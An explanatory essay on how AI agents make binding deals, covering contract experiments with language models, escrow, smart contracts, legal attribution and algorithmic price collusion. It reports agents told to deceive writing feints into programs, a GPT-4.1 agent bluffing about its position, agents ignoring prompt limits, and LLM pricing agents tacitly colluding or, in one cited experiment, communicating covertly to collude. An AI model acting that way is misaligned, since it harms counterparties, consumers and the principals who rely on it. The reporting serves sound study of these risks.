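On half of the boards, the red player could reach the goal alone but the blue player could not. For example, the red player might cross in six moves using its own chips, keep 10 chips and score 70. The blue player, one red chip short, would score 0. The red player would lose 5 points by giving up that chip, but the blue player could then finish with about 70, so both could gain from a deal.

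For example, the blue player could supply the chips for two of the red player's moves in return. The red player would then score 75 and the blue player 65. But the blue player has mostly blue chips to offer, so the red player first has to find a route that crosses blue squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models often missed such opportunities.

Coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. In about half of these contracts, each side paid for the same number of squares, even though only one side needed help. Six per cent of pairs with coded contracts did better than both players could have done alone, compared with none of the pairs without a contract.

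Shared points let the stronger player get points directly in return for its help, and it often did. On 39 per cent of these boards, only one player was due to receive any points from the other. The stronger player also got more when it could see how much its partner needed it. In a test with GPT-4.1, it negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions and chips, and 5.1 when they could not.

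The agents often failed to achieve these gains. GPT-4.1 agents signed a points contract in every game, but they never both beat their solo scores on these boards. A points contract rewards the stronger player if the weaker one finishes, but it does not oblige the stronger player to hand over any chips, so that help still depends on non-binding promises.

### Plain words and code

Natural-language contracts did the most harm on boards where each player needed two chips from the other. On these boards, both players finished in 46 per cent of games with a natural-language contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with coded terms.

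Mistaken approvals by the judge probably do not explain this result. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 in 1,155 moves, although a check of approved moves would not catch any that the judge wrongly refused.

The players' own behaviour explains more of the difference. Coded and natural-language contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four between them. With coded contracts, players usually tried to cover the rest with extra promises, proposing 3.0 per game and accepting 1.4, compared with 1.4 and 0.7 with natural-language contracts. Models that turned down an extra deal usually gave the existing contract as a reason (94 per cent of the time when it was in natural language and 74 per cent when it was coded).

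The experiment does not show that language itself was the problem. Under coded terms, both players also had to confirm a summary of what they had agreed, which may have helped them notice what was missing. A plain-English summary might work just as well.

### Agents that learn to commit

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about contracts. Experiments with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, show whether agents can discover the value of commitment without prior knowledge of contracts.

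In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), Andreas Haupt, Phillip Christoffersen and colleagues let learning agents agree to binding transfers of reward. According to Tewolde and colleagues, some forms of these contracts rule out inefficient equilibria but can divide the gains unequally.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, had agents commit to actions instead of payments. Each round has three steps:

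1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. After seeing all the proposals, every agent decides whether to commit.
3. If all of them commit, the software carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent chooses freely.

The agents learn by policy gradients, which repeatedly adjust an agent's behaviour to raise its expected reward. Zhu and colleagues have each agent work out how a change in its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit, whereas many policy-gradient methods treat the other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

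Agents trained with the method played a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. They learned to propose cooperation and commit to it nearly every time, and to defect whenever they failed to reach a commitment. Agents that trained independently, with no way to commit, learned to defect.

Agents using the formal-contracts method did too. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a suitable set of possible contracts and hand-written rules. Their result is therefore weak evidence against payment contracts in general, and language models used such contracts successfully in CoopEval.

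Longer commitments made more deals possible. In another of their games, a player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2, but both get nothing if they both try it. No agreement for a single round can benefit both players, but over two rounds they can take turns and each come out 1 ahead. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns.

The method also worked in a public goods game with up to ten agents, who agreed on a joint plan more than 99 per cent of the time. Training there penalised proposals that would leave any player worse off. The penalty makes agreements easier to reach, but a company may not want its agent to learn to look after the other side's interests.

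### Models that read each other's programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models could understand the kind of code that program equilibrium depends on. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

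The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and the programs' names. Its accuracy was still 84 per cent after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models would probably score higher, but the test covers only how a program treats a partner that never cheats.

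In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other in two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. After each match, the agents could read the program their opponent had just used and rewrite their own.

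Some agents had instructions to deceive when it benefited them, some to avoid deception, and some simply to maximize their score. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they wrote feints into their programs, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The agents instructed to avoid deception often wrote countermeasures against exploitation.

In this experiment, a program binds its author for only one match, and the author can then replace it. The set-up therefore combines program equilibrium with ordinary repeated play, so some of the cooperation may come from repetition.

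Lin and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program in response to the other player's code, with game scores and automated software tests as feedback. The method worked in several coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. Players in such games have little reason to cheat, so the results do not show whether it would resist exploitation.

### Preventing a bank run

A bank run resembles a Stag Hunt more than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a depositor is better off staying if enough others do. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated bank runs and two related problems with seven recent language models. In the bank run, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw, and heavy withdrawals force the bank to sell its assets cheaply. In the debt game, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose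 investments have not yet paid out. In the crowdfunding game, a project needs pledges from 14 of 15 investors.

Fu and colleagues compared three kinds of commitment:

- **Paid commitments.** The bank, borrower or project founder offers to pay participants who agree to keep their money in. Those who accept cannot leave early.
- **Central agreements.** The same party asks for commitments without paying for them. Participants can leave after giving one round's notice.
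- **Coalitions.** Participants organise themselves, share information about their commitments, and must give notice before leaving.

Each model played every version five times, and all the agents in a game used the same model. The table shows how often the bank survived, the borrower repaid its debts, or the project launched.

| | Bank run | Debt | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No commitments** | 23% | 17% | 77% |
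| **Paid commitments** | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| **Central agreements** | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| **Coalitions** | 74% | 57% | 86% |

Committing early seems to help. When participants had committed more than 45 per cent of the money within three rounds, 82 per cent of games succeeded, compared with 37 per cent when they had committed no more than 10 per cent. An early commitment keeps money in the bank and gives the remaining depositors a reason to stay. But the comparison may also reflect differences between models, since a model that readily commits may be less likely to withdraw anyway.

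Any payment a bank promises depositors adds to its debts, so banks made few offers, and payments secured less money than coalitions did. Fu and colleagues conclude that communication matters more than compensation. Their experiment can't establish this, because the three arrangements also differ in who starts them, who can see the total, and whether participants may leave.

Payment also produced the most crowdfunding launches. Claude Sonnet agents launched a project in all five games with payments and in none of the 15 without them. In the debt game, coalitions failed every time for both GPT models in the study, while DeepSeek's banks survived every game even without commitments. Because results differed by model, a marketplace would need to test an arrangement on the models that will use it.

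In the bank-run and debt games, agreements that participants could leave after giving notice worked better than irrevocable paid ones. When the danger is a sudden rush to leave, slowing departures may be enough.

### No deal, a bad deal or a misapplied deal

A binding agreement can fail because nobody signs it, because its terms are bad, or because somebody misapplies good terms. Better enforcement helps only with the third problem.

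Failing to agree on a coded contract matters less when agents keep their promises without one. In the board game, Claude Haiku 4.5 signed only 54 per cent of the coded contracts on offer, the lowest rate of any model. Both players still finished in 86 per cent of its games, because it kept nearly every promise it made. An unreliable model such as Qwen3-30B stands to lose much more when it fails to agree on a contract.

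A bad deal can leave an agent worse off than no deal, because the agent cannot back out. In CoopEval's Public Goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged a payoff of 0.85 with contracts, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player receives under full cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe it as sometimes "overly nice" when negotiating contracts.

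Agents can also accept false claims when negotiating. In a board game that neither player could finish alone, one GPT-4.1 agent claimed that it could. Its partner, also GPT-4.1, accepted this and offered an extra chip to win it over. The final contract was still balanced, with three chips going each way, but a more skilful bluffer might have got better terms. Software that enforces the contract perfectly would not detect the bluff.

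The judge misapplied a deal in each of its three known errors in the board game. In one, it let a player enter a square next to the two that the contract covered. Terms written as code avoid this kind of mistake, but Wyse and colleagues warn that such terms may work less well when the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

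## Agents that deal for people, and what makes their deals hold

When agents trade for real people, somebody has to hand over the goods and the money afterwards.

### A market in an office

For a week in December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let agents trade their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that each person spent less than ten minutes telling the model Claude what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices and in what style. After that, nobody could intervene. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on the company's messaging system. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

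The agents had neither goods nor money, so people had to carry out these deals. At the end of the experiment, the employees met and exchanged their things. Anthropic handled the payments by adjusting the $100 gift card it owed each participant, so no buyer could refuse to pay. A seller could have kept a snowboard that their agent had sold, but would then have had to face the colleague who bought it. The experiment shows that agents can reach deals that willing colleagues will honour, which is much easier than making deals hold between strangers.

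Anthropic ran four versions of the market and revealed only afterwards which one counted. In two of them, everybody had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. The gap may be smaller elsewhere. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford University's HAI research institute, reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more in retail price negotiations.

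People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, hardly noticed that they got worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave an average rating of 4.05 to deals made by Opus and 4.06 to deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. People who don't notice a poor deal won't complain or try to get out of it, so complaints would be a bad guide to how well agents serve their principals.

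Agents also misunderstood what people wanted. One bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. *Project Swap* (2026) describes a second market in which Anthropic studied this problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for them. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings matched theirs on 61 per cent of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent ordered about 27 as its principal did, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing.

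Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their principals. It then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. Similarly, in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on its prices or its chance of a sale. Stronger enforcement wouldn't solve either problem, and would only hold people more firmly to swaps they did not want.

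### Hard bargains and bad ones

Larger simulations show how stronger negotiators behave differently. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations in which five models from 2025 bargained over 600 products. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. The agents could say anything they liked, but only a formal offer that the other side accepted created a binding deal.

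OpenAI's o3 did best. It closed a deal more than 95 per cent of the time when a profitable one was possible, and it took 47 per cent of the gain as a buyer and 77 per cent as a seller. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded fastest. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, getting only 24 per cent of the gain, and it also closed the fewest deals, at 86 per cent.

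A competition at MIT seems to show the opposite. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts the contestants had written. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that warm agents did better, while aggressive ones sometimes got good terms but more often reached deadlock. The results can both hold if an agent can ask for an aggressive price without negotiating in an aggressive manner, as o3 did when it asked for a lot and then gave way.

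The worst outcomes in the 15,000 negotiations were sales of products for which the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so at least one side had to lose. There were 200 such products, and most models usually made no deal on them. But GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 per cent of these cases when o3 was the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 per cent. Their prompts included instructions to refuse such deals and to work out their gain before accepting. In Stanford HAI's article, an agent bought an iPhone for $900 for somebody who had hoped to spend $500.

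Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but when a deal is binding, the principal has to pay for each one. A principal can protect itself with a limit outside the agent's control, such as a payment account that blocks payments above $500. An instruction in the prompt is a weaker safeguard, because the other side can try to talk the agent out of following it throughout the negotiation.

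### How much should the other side know?

An agent needs to know its principal's limit, but the other side could use that figure to demand more. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including several of the latest, with different amounts of information about the other side. "Coarse" information was a hint, such as the other agent's ranking of the goods, while "full" information gave its exact values. The table shows the percentage of possible gains the agents achieved when they all used the same model.

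| | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| **Trading goods, GPT-6 Sol** | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| **Trading goods, Claude Sonnet 5** | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| **Auction, Claude Opus 5.5** | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| **Auction, Grok 4.7** | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the auction, three buyers and three sellers simultaneously named one final price each. The rules nearly always paired buyers and sellers who could gain from trading. But when the agents knew exactly how much the others stood to gain, sellers generally asked for more and buyers offered less, so many offers fell below the asking prices. This resembles incompatible demands in the 60/40 game.

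Full information did less harm when agents could reply to each other. In bargaining over a single item with up to six messages, it improved the results of seven of the ten models. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal from 0 to 1 by how equally it divided the gain, with 0 for no deal. Grok 4.7 was an exception. With full information, its agents agreed every time, up from 80 per cent, but the average score of their agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. A 67–33 split would score about 0.89, while a score of 0.17 would mean a split more lopsided than 95–5. The agent that made the first offer took most of the gain.

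Detailed information becomes more useful as deals become more complicated. When agents had ten kinds of goods to exchange instead of two, full information raised the gains for nine models and barely affected the tenth. In another approach, a mediator received the exact values and proposed the trade with the highest total gain, which each agent could accept or refuse. This produced nearly the best possible results in markets where agents negotiating directly did better with coarse information, but the principals would have to trust the mediator with their secrets.

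People may already trust their own agents too much. In simulated supply-chain bargaining, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that buyers' agents disclosed private information truthfully at an average rate of about 50 per cent, and deceptively at a rate of 4 per cent or less.

### What companies already do

The trade-press article *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting terms are binding. The best-documented case is Walmart's trial of Pactum's software in Canada. Remko van Hoek and colleagues, some of whom worked at Walmart, described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. The software negotiated with 89 suppliers and reached a deal with 64 per cent of them, against a target of 20 per cent. Walmart saved 1.5 per cent on average and got more time to pay.

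These contracts hold because people still decide for the supplier, and because two registered companies that expect to keep trading are liable for the result. The trial is good evidence that software can negotiate routine contracts, but it provides little evidence about deals between two agents, where perhaps nobody on either side has read the terms.

### Four ways to make a deal hold

MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes a platform that cuts the time farmers and food buyers need to reach a deal from days to 22 seconds. Delivering the fruit still takes days, and either side may get a better offer before it arrives. Four kinds of enforcement could hold them to the deal.

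| | Who can check the commitment | Who can undo it | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract law** | The parties, and later a court | Both parties together, or a court | Parties that nobody can find or that cannot pay, and deals too small to sue over |
| **Platform with escrow** | The platform, from its own records | The platform, within its rules | Conduct elsewhere, or by the platform itself |
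| **Smart contract** | Anyone who can read the code | Nobody, unless the code allows it or the network rewrites its record | Anything except the assets deposited in it |
| **Attested code** | Anyone who knows the code and trusts the chip's maker | Whoever controls the machine, by switching it off | What a neural network will decide, and whether its inputs are true |

### When an agent's deal binds its principal

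Nearly every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents formed it, as long as the law attributes their actions to the person who would be bound. Anthropic therefore went too far when it wrote, after Project Deal, that legal frameworks for models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet".

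These laws treat an electronic agent as a tool, not as an agent in the legal sense. A human agent who ignores a spending limit generally binds the principal only if the principal gave the seller reason to believe that the agent had the authority. With a tool, the main question is whose tool it was, so the iPhone buyer probably owes the $900 unless the seller knew, or should have known, that something had gone wrong. The Uniform Act lets people cancel some deals if they made an error with the *other* side's software and had no chance to correct it, but that does not help someone whose own agent made the error.

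International rules are similar. A 2005 United Nations convention recognizes contracts between two automated systems in the countries that have joined it. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. The model law attributes a system's actions to whoever uses the system to perform them, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected result alone does not change this, but an optional article makes an exception when the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known this.

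Suppose the supplier's agent promises to reserve capacity and the supplier then sells it to someone else. A court would usually order the supplier to pay for the retailer's loss rather than to deliver. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, damages of 2 would exactly cover the retailer's loss. They would also make cooperation the dominant action, as the earlier side payment of 2 did.

But the parties cannot set the penalty as high as they like, because courts in the United States generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum far above any reasonable estimate of the loss. A lawsuit also costs far more than a typical Project Deal trade was worth, so the threat to sue over a small deal has little credibility.

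### Platforms and escrow

A platform can enforce small deals cheaply by holding the money. Suppose the retailer agrees to pay 100 for the capacity:

1. The retailer pays the 100 to the platform.
2. The supplier provides the capacity.
3. The retailer confirms this, and the platform pays the supplier.
4. If the retailer complains, the platform examines the evidence and decides who gets the money.

Having the platform hold the retailer's payment protects the supplier from a buyer that doesn't pay, but it doesn't stop the supplier from selling the capacity to a rival for 130. The platform would only return the retailer's money, and the supplier would be 30 better off. To make the promise binding, the platform also needs a deposit of more than 30 from the supplier. The platform gains by finding suppliers at fault if it keeps forfeited deposits, while retailers have a reason to complain falsely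 if the deposits go to them. Someone must still judge the facts, and the platform sees only what passes through it, so it could not tell, for example, whether the retailer had broken a promise to buy from nobody else.

A Singapore case shows that a platform's own promises matter too. In 2017 a technical fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a trading program owned by B2C2 sell ether at about 250 times the market price to other customers' accounts, which bought it automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2.

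Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. Both sides had used programs, so the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the code, and found that he had not set out to exploit such a mistake. That test will be harder to apply to an LLM agent, because its owner may never have considered the price the agent later sets.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. That would be a problem for deals that cross platforms.

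### Code that pays out by itself

A smart contract replaces the escrow holder with a program on a blockchain, a record that many independent computers keep jointly. The supplier and the retailer send their deposits to the program, which pays them out when its conditions are met. Neither party can stop the payment. Anyone can read the code beforehand, but they may miss a flaw.

The program can move only the assets it holds, and it cannot check what happens in a factory. Somebody has to report whether the supplier provided the capacity, so the contract is no more reliable than that report. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) likewise point out that an AI agent's commitment can be perfectly credible and still produce the wrong result because somebody supplied false information.

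Enforcing a contract exactly as coded also enforces any mistakes in the code. In 2016 an attacker took about $50 million worth of ether from an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw in its smart contract, which ran as written. Most of Ethereum's users then adopted a version of the record that undid the theft, while a minority kept the original, which survives as Ethereum Classic. A network can therefore break a machine-enforced commitment if enough of its members agree, but nobody would take such a drastic step over an ordinary bad deal.

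### Who decides which promise comes first?

Even without an escrow holder, an intermediary has to put the transactions in order before the network runs them, and it usually sees them first. Sun and colleagues describe how this intermediary can simulate the outcome of each possible order and insert its own trades to make a profit, called maximal extractable value.

Suppose a program trades tokens for dollars from a pool of 100 tokens and $10,000. It sets its prices so that the number of tokens times the number of dollars always stays at 1,000,000. A trader who pays in $1,000 would normally receive 9.09 tokens. Other trades might come first and raise the price, so the trader signs a binding order to pay $1,000 for no fewer than 8.28 tokens. The intermediary sees this and places its own trades on either side of it:

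| Step | Dollars in the pool | Tokens in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 10,000 | 100 |
| **The intermediary pays $500 for 4.76 tokens** | 10,500 | 95.24 |
| **The trader pays $1,000 for 8.28 tokens** | 11,500 | 86.96 |
| **The intermediary sells 4.76 tokens for $597** | 10,903 | 91.72 |

The intermediary makes $97, ignoring fees, and the trader gets 0.81 fewer tokens. Every program has run as written and nobody has broken a promise. The trader lost money because the order was binding and revealed the worst terms the trader would accept. Sun and colleagues compare this to an auctioneer who inserts a fake bid after seeing the real ones. Programs that can simulate each other can use this to cooperate, but here only the intermediary can simulate, and it uses that advantage to take money from the trader.

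A trader can insist on at least 9 tokens, which would cut the intermediary's profit to about $11, but the order would then fail whenever honest trades moved the price slightly. Traders can also hide their orders until the sequence is fixed, for instance by encrypting them or by sending them through a private channel whose operator they have to trust.

Sun and colleagues (2023) put the incentives in these markets at several million to billions of dollars. The problem has persisted through several redesigns. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) surveys markets from trading floors to AI agents and treats control over the order of transactions as one of the main constraints on market design. It concludes that the theoretical limits remain and "only their cost moves".

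Deposits can discipline intermediaries, but only up to the amount deposited. Sun and colleagues note that penalties work badly when cheating occasionally offers an enormous prize, and they mention losses of $20 million from this imbalance. In April 2023 the operator of an Ethereum validator, a computer that proposes the next set of transactions, got an early look at the trades of several bots that were themselves exploiting other traders. The operator rearranged the trades and took about $25 million from the bots. A validator's deposit was 32 ether, then worth less than $60,000, so the network's own penalty was far too small and the dispute ended up in court. US prosecutors charged two brothers with fraud in 2024, and their first trial ended without a verdict in November 2025.

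### Proving which program is running

Program equilibrium depends on agents seeing each other's code, but a company could show its partner one program and run another. Attested hardware addresses this with a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a chip that *Conditional Recall* proposed for making a seller forget. It works in four steps:

1. The supplier loads its agent's program into the protected area.
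2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip has.
3. The retailer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has inspected.
4. If they match, the retailer's agent begins to negotiate.

The supplier cannot change the program without changing the fingerprint, but it can still switch the machine off. Attestation therefore shows which program is making the promise but does not guarantee that the program will be running when the promise falls due. The retailer also has to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has broken into the hardware.

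If the supplier uses an LLM agent, the retailer could confirm the agent's model and prompt and still not know what it will agree to. The prompt may also contain the supplier's lowest price, which the supplier would want to hide from the retailer. A small, readable program around the model would be easier to attest. It could, for example, refuse any deal below that price or block a second sale of capacity the agent has already promised. An auditor could inspect the program without showing it to the retailer.

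Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware, because they let anyone check that a computation ran correctly by checking a short certificate. When Sun and colleagues wrote in 2023, such proofs could handle a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and made it 10 to 20 times slower to run. Most real systems therefore watched for cheating and punished it afterwards, which still requires a deposit large enough to deter cheating or an owner whom a court can find.

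## Agreements that harm outsiders

Deposits and smart contracts can enforce a cartel agreement just as they can enforce a sale. Suppose two sellers of similar machine parts each set either a high or a low price. The table gives their profits, seller 1's first, with figures from Salop's *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination* (1982).

| | Seller 2 charges the high price | Seller 2 charges the low price |
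|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges the high price** | 100, 100 | −10, 140 |
| **Seller 1 charges the low price** | 140, −10 | 70, 70 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. If each seller binds itself to charge the high price if and only if the other does, each earns 100 instead of 70. The sellers can therefore fix prices using the same conditional commitment that made the deal between the supplier and the retailer possible.

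To calculate the buyers' losses, suppose each seller has fixed costs of 10 and earns 10 per part at the high price or 5 at the low one. The profits above imply that the sellers supply a total of 22 parts if both charge the high price and 32 if both charge the low price. Under the agreement, the 22 remaining buyers each pay 5 more, or 110 in total. Another ten buyers no longer buy, and each loses the gain of about 2.50 they would have made at the low price, or 25 in total. The sellers gain 60 and the buyers lose 135, so the agreement is a Pareto improvement only among the sellers.

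### Promises to match a rival's price

Courts will not enforce a price-fixing contract between competitors, but they will enforce a seller's promise to its customers to match any lower price. If both sellers make this promise, neither can undercut the other, because the other's price falls automatically. Only the outcomes with equal prices remain, and both sellers prefer 100 to 70.

Salop points out two further advantages for the sellers. A customer who wants the lower price has to report the rival's offer, which exposes secret discounts. A seller can also raise its price first without losing customers, because they keep paying the rival's lower price until the rival raises its price too.

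Buyers may accept such terms even though the terms hurt buyers as a group. Salop makes this argument about a related clause, in which a seller promises a customer the lowest price it gives anyone. Each buyer values the protection, and most of the harm from weaker competition falls on other buyers. A buyer that competes with those others may even welcome that harm.

The effect depends on what sellers can promise. Hviid and Shaffer, in *Do Low-Price Guarantees Facilitate Collusion?*, found that competitive prices return if sellers can also promise to beat a rival's announced price. A seller can then post a high price and still undercut its rival through the promise, without announcing a lower price for the rival to match. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Competitive Price-Matching Guarantees* shows that even promises to match a rival's price can lower prices in some markets.

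In the laboratory experiment *Are Low-Price Compromises Collusion Guarantees?*, almost everyone who could offer price matching did, and prices rose close to the collusive level. Evidence from real markets is mixed. Cabral, Duerr and colleagues (2021), in *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion*, cite a British supermarket whose promise to beat rivals' prices led to lower prices, and two American retailers whose prices rose by 6 per cent after they promised to match.

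Cabral and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where Shell offered price matching to its loyalty-card holders in May 2015. Within weeks, stations began raising prices by about 3 cents a litre around noon, led by Shell and its largest competitor, Aral. Stations close to a Shell station were more likely to copy the rise. Being close to an Aral station, which offered no price matching, had a weaker effect. Cabral and colleagues suggest that a station has less reason to keep its price low when Shell matches it, because the low price wins fewer customers. Shell had made a binding commitment to its customers, but the study does not rely on any private communication between the chains.

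### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing programs can reach high prices without promising each other anything. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two sellers that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered the last price each seller had charged. For every combination of last prices, it estimated the long-run profit from each price it could charge next, which made 3,375 estimates in all. After each round, it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often as the simulation went on.

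The pricing programs could communicate only through their prices and had no commitment devices. They still earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over competing sellers. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices, much as in the theory of repeated games.

Calvano and colleagues found good evidence that punishment was keeping prices high, rather than the programs having learned badly. When they removed the programs' memory, so that neither could punish the other, most of the extra profit disappeared. Most of it also disappeared when the programs gave little weight to future profits.

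The main criticism is that learning is too slow. At one typical setting, it took 850,000 rounds, which is over 2,300 years for a shop that changes its price daily and about 590 days for one that changes it every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a company would still have to endure a long period of poor decisions, during which competitors might exploit the program.

Language models avoid this problem because their developers have already trained them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program. Again there was no commitment, and the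 agents could communicate only through prices.

Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Small differences in the instructions had a large effect. Agents told a second time to protect profits came close to monopoly profits. Agents told instead that lower prices usually bring more sales charged less, though still more than competitive sellers would.

To find out why the agents set high prices, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its price by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. Avoiding price wars was therefore one reason for the high prices, but it may not be the main one. When the competitor changed its price by $1, agents with the profit-focused instructions moved theirs in the same direction by only about 10 cents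 in the next round, and the other agents by about 2 cents.

Fish and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-5.2, when sellers used different kinds of pricing agent, and when demand changed randomly. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model sellers with several products divided the markets between them, also without direct communication. These markets are much simpler than real ones, which have more sellers and new entrants, but agents in real markets may be able to talk to each other. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models communicated through other channels to collude.

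### Petrol prices before and after

The best field evidence on pricing software comes from German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) could not observe which stations used the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed suddenly in several ways at once, for example by responding faster to competitors. Stations that adopt software may differ in other ways that affect their margins, so the researchers used each brand's overall adoption rate to help isolate the software's effect.

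In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues found that in areas with two stations, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38 per cent, when both adopted the software, but did not change when only one did. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), later put the average increase at about 15 per cent across all adopting stations, and at almost 40 per cent in areas with two or three stations that all adopted.

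Better demand forecasts could also raise margins, but they should help a station whether or not its competitor has the software. The timing also suggests learning, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted it. By then, stations were more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, which makes undercutting pointless.

Assad and colleagues know of no direct evidence that the companies behaved anticompetitively, and their data show no communication or commitment. But the researchers could not inspect the software. Two stations might have used the same supplier, whose program could have coordinated their prices. Shell had also introduced its price-matching promise two years earlier, so this market had at least one commitment.

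### Laws written for agreements

Competition law in the United States and the European Union prohibits certain ways of reaching high prices, not high prices themselves. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", which include looser forms of coordination. Two sellers that independently watch each other's prices and keep their own high do not normally break either law. Clark and Ershov conclude that simply adopting pricing software is legal in most countries, even if it results in tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an agreement.

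This focus on agreements made sense when people set prices. High prices can have innocent causes, and courts could not inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head, but they could use a message between competitors as evidence. Two agents like those Fish and colleagues tested would leave no such message. A seller might even ask its model in advance whether it would collude and get the answer no, as Fish and colleagues did when they asked ChatGPT.

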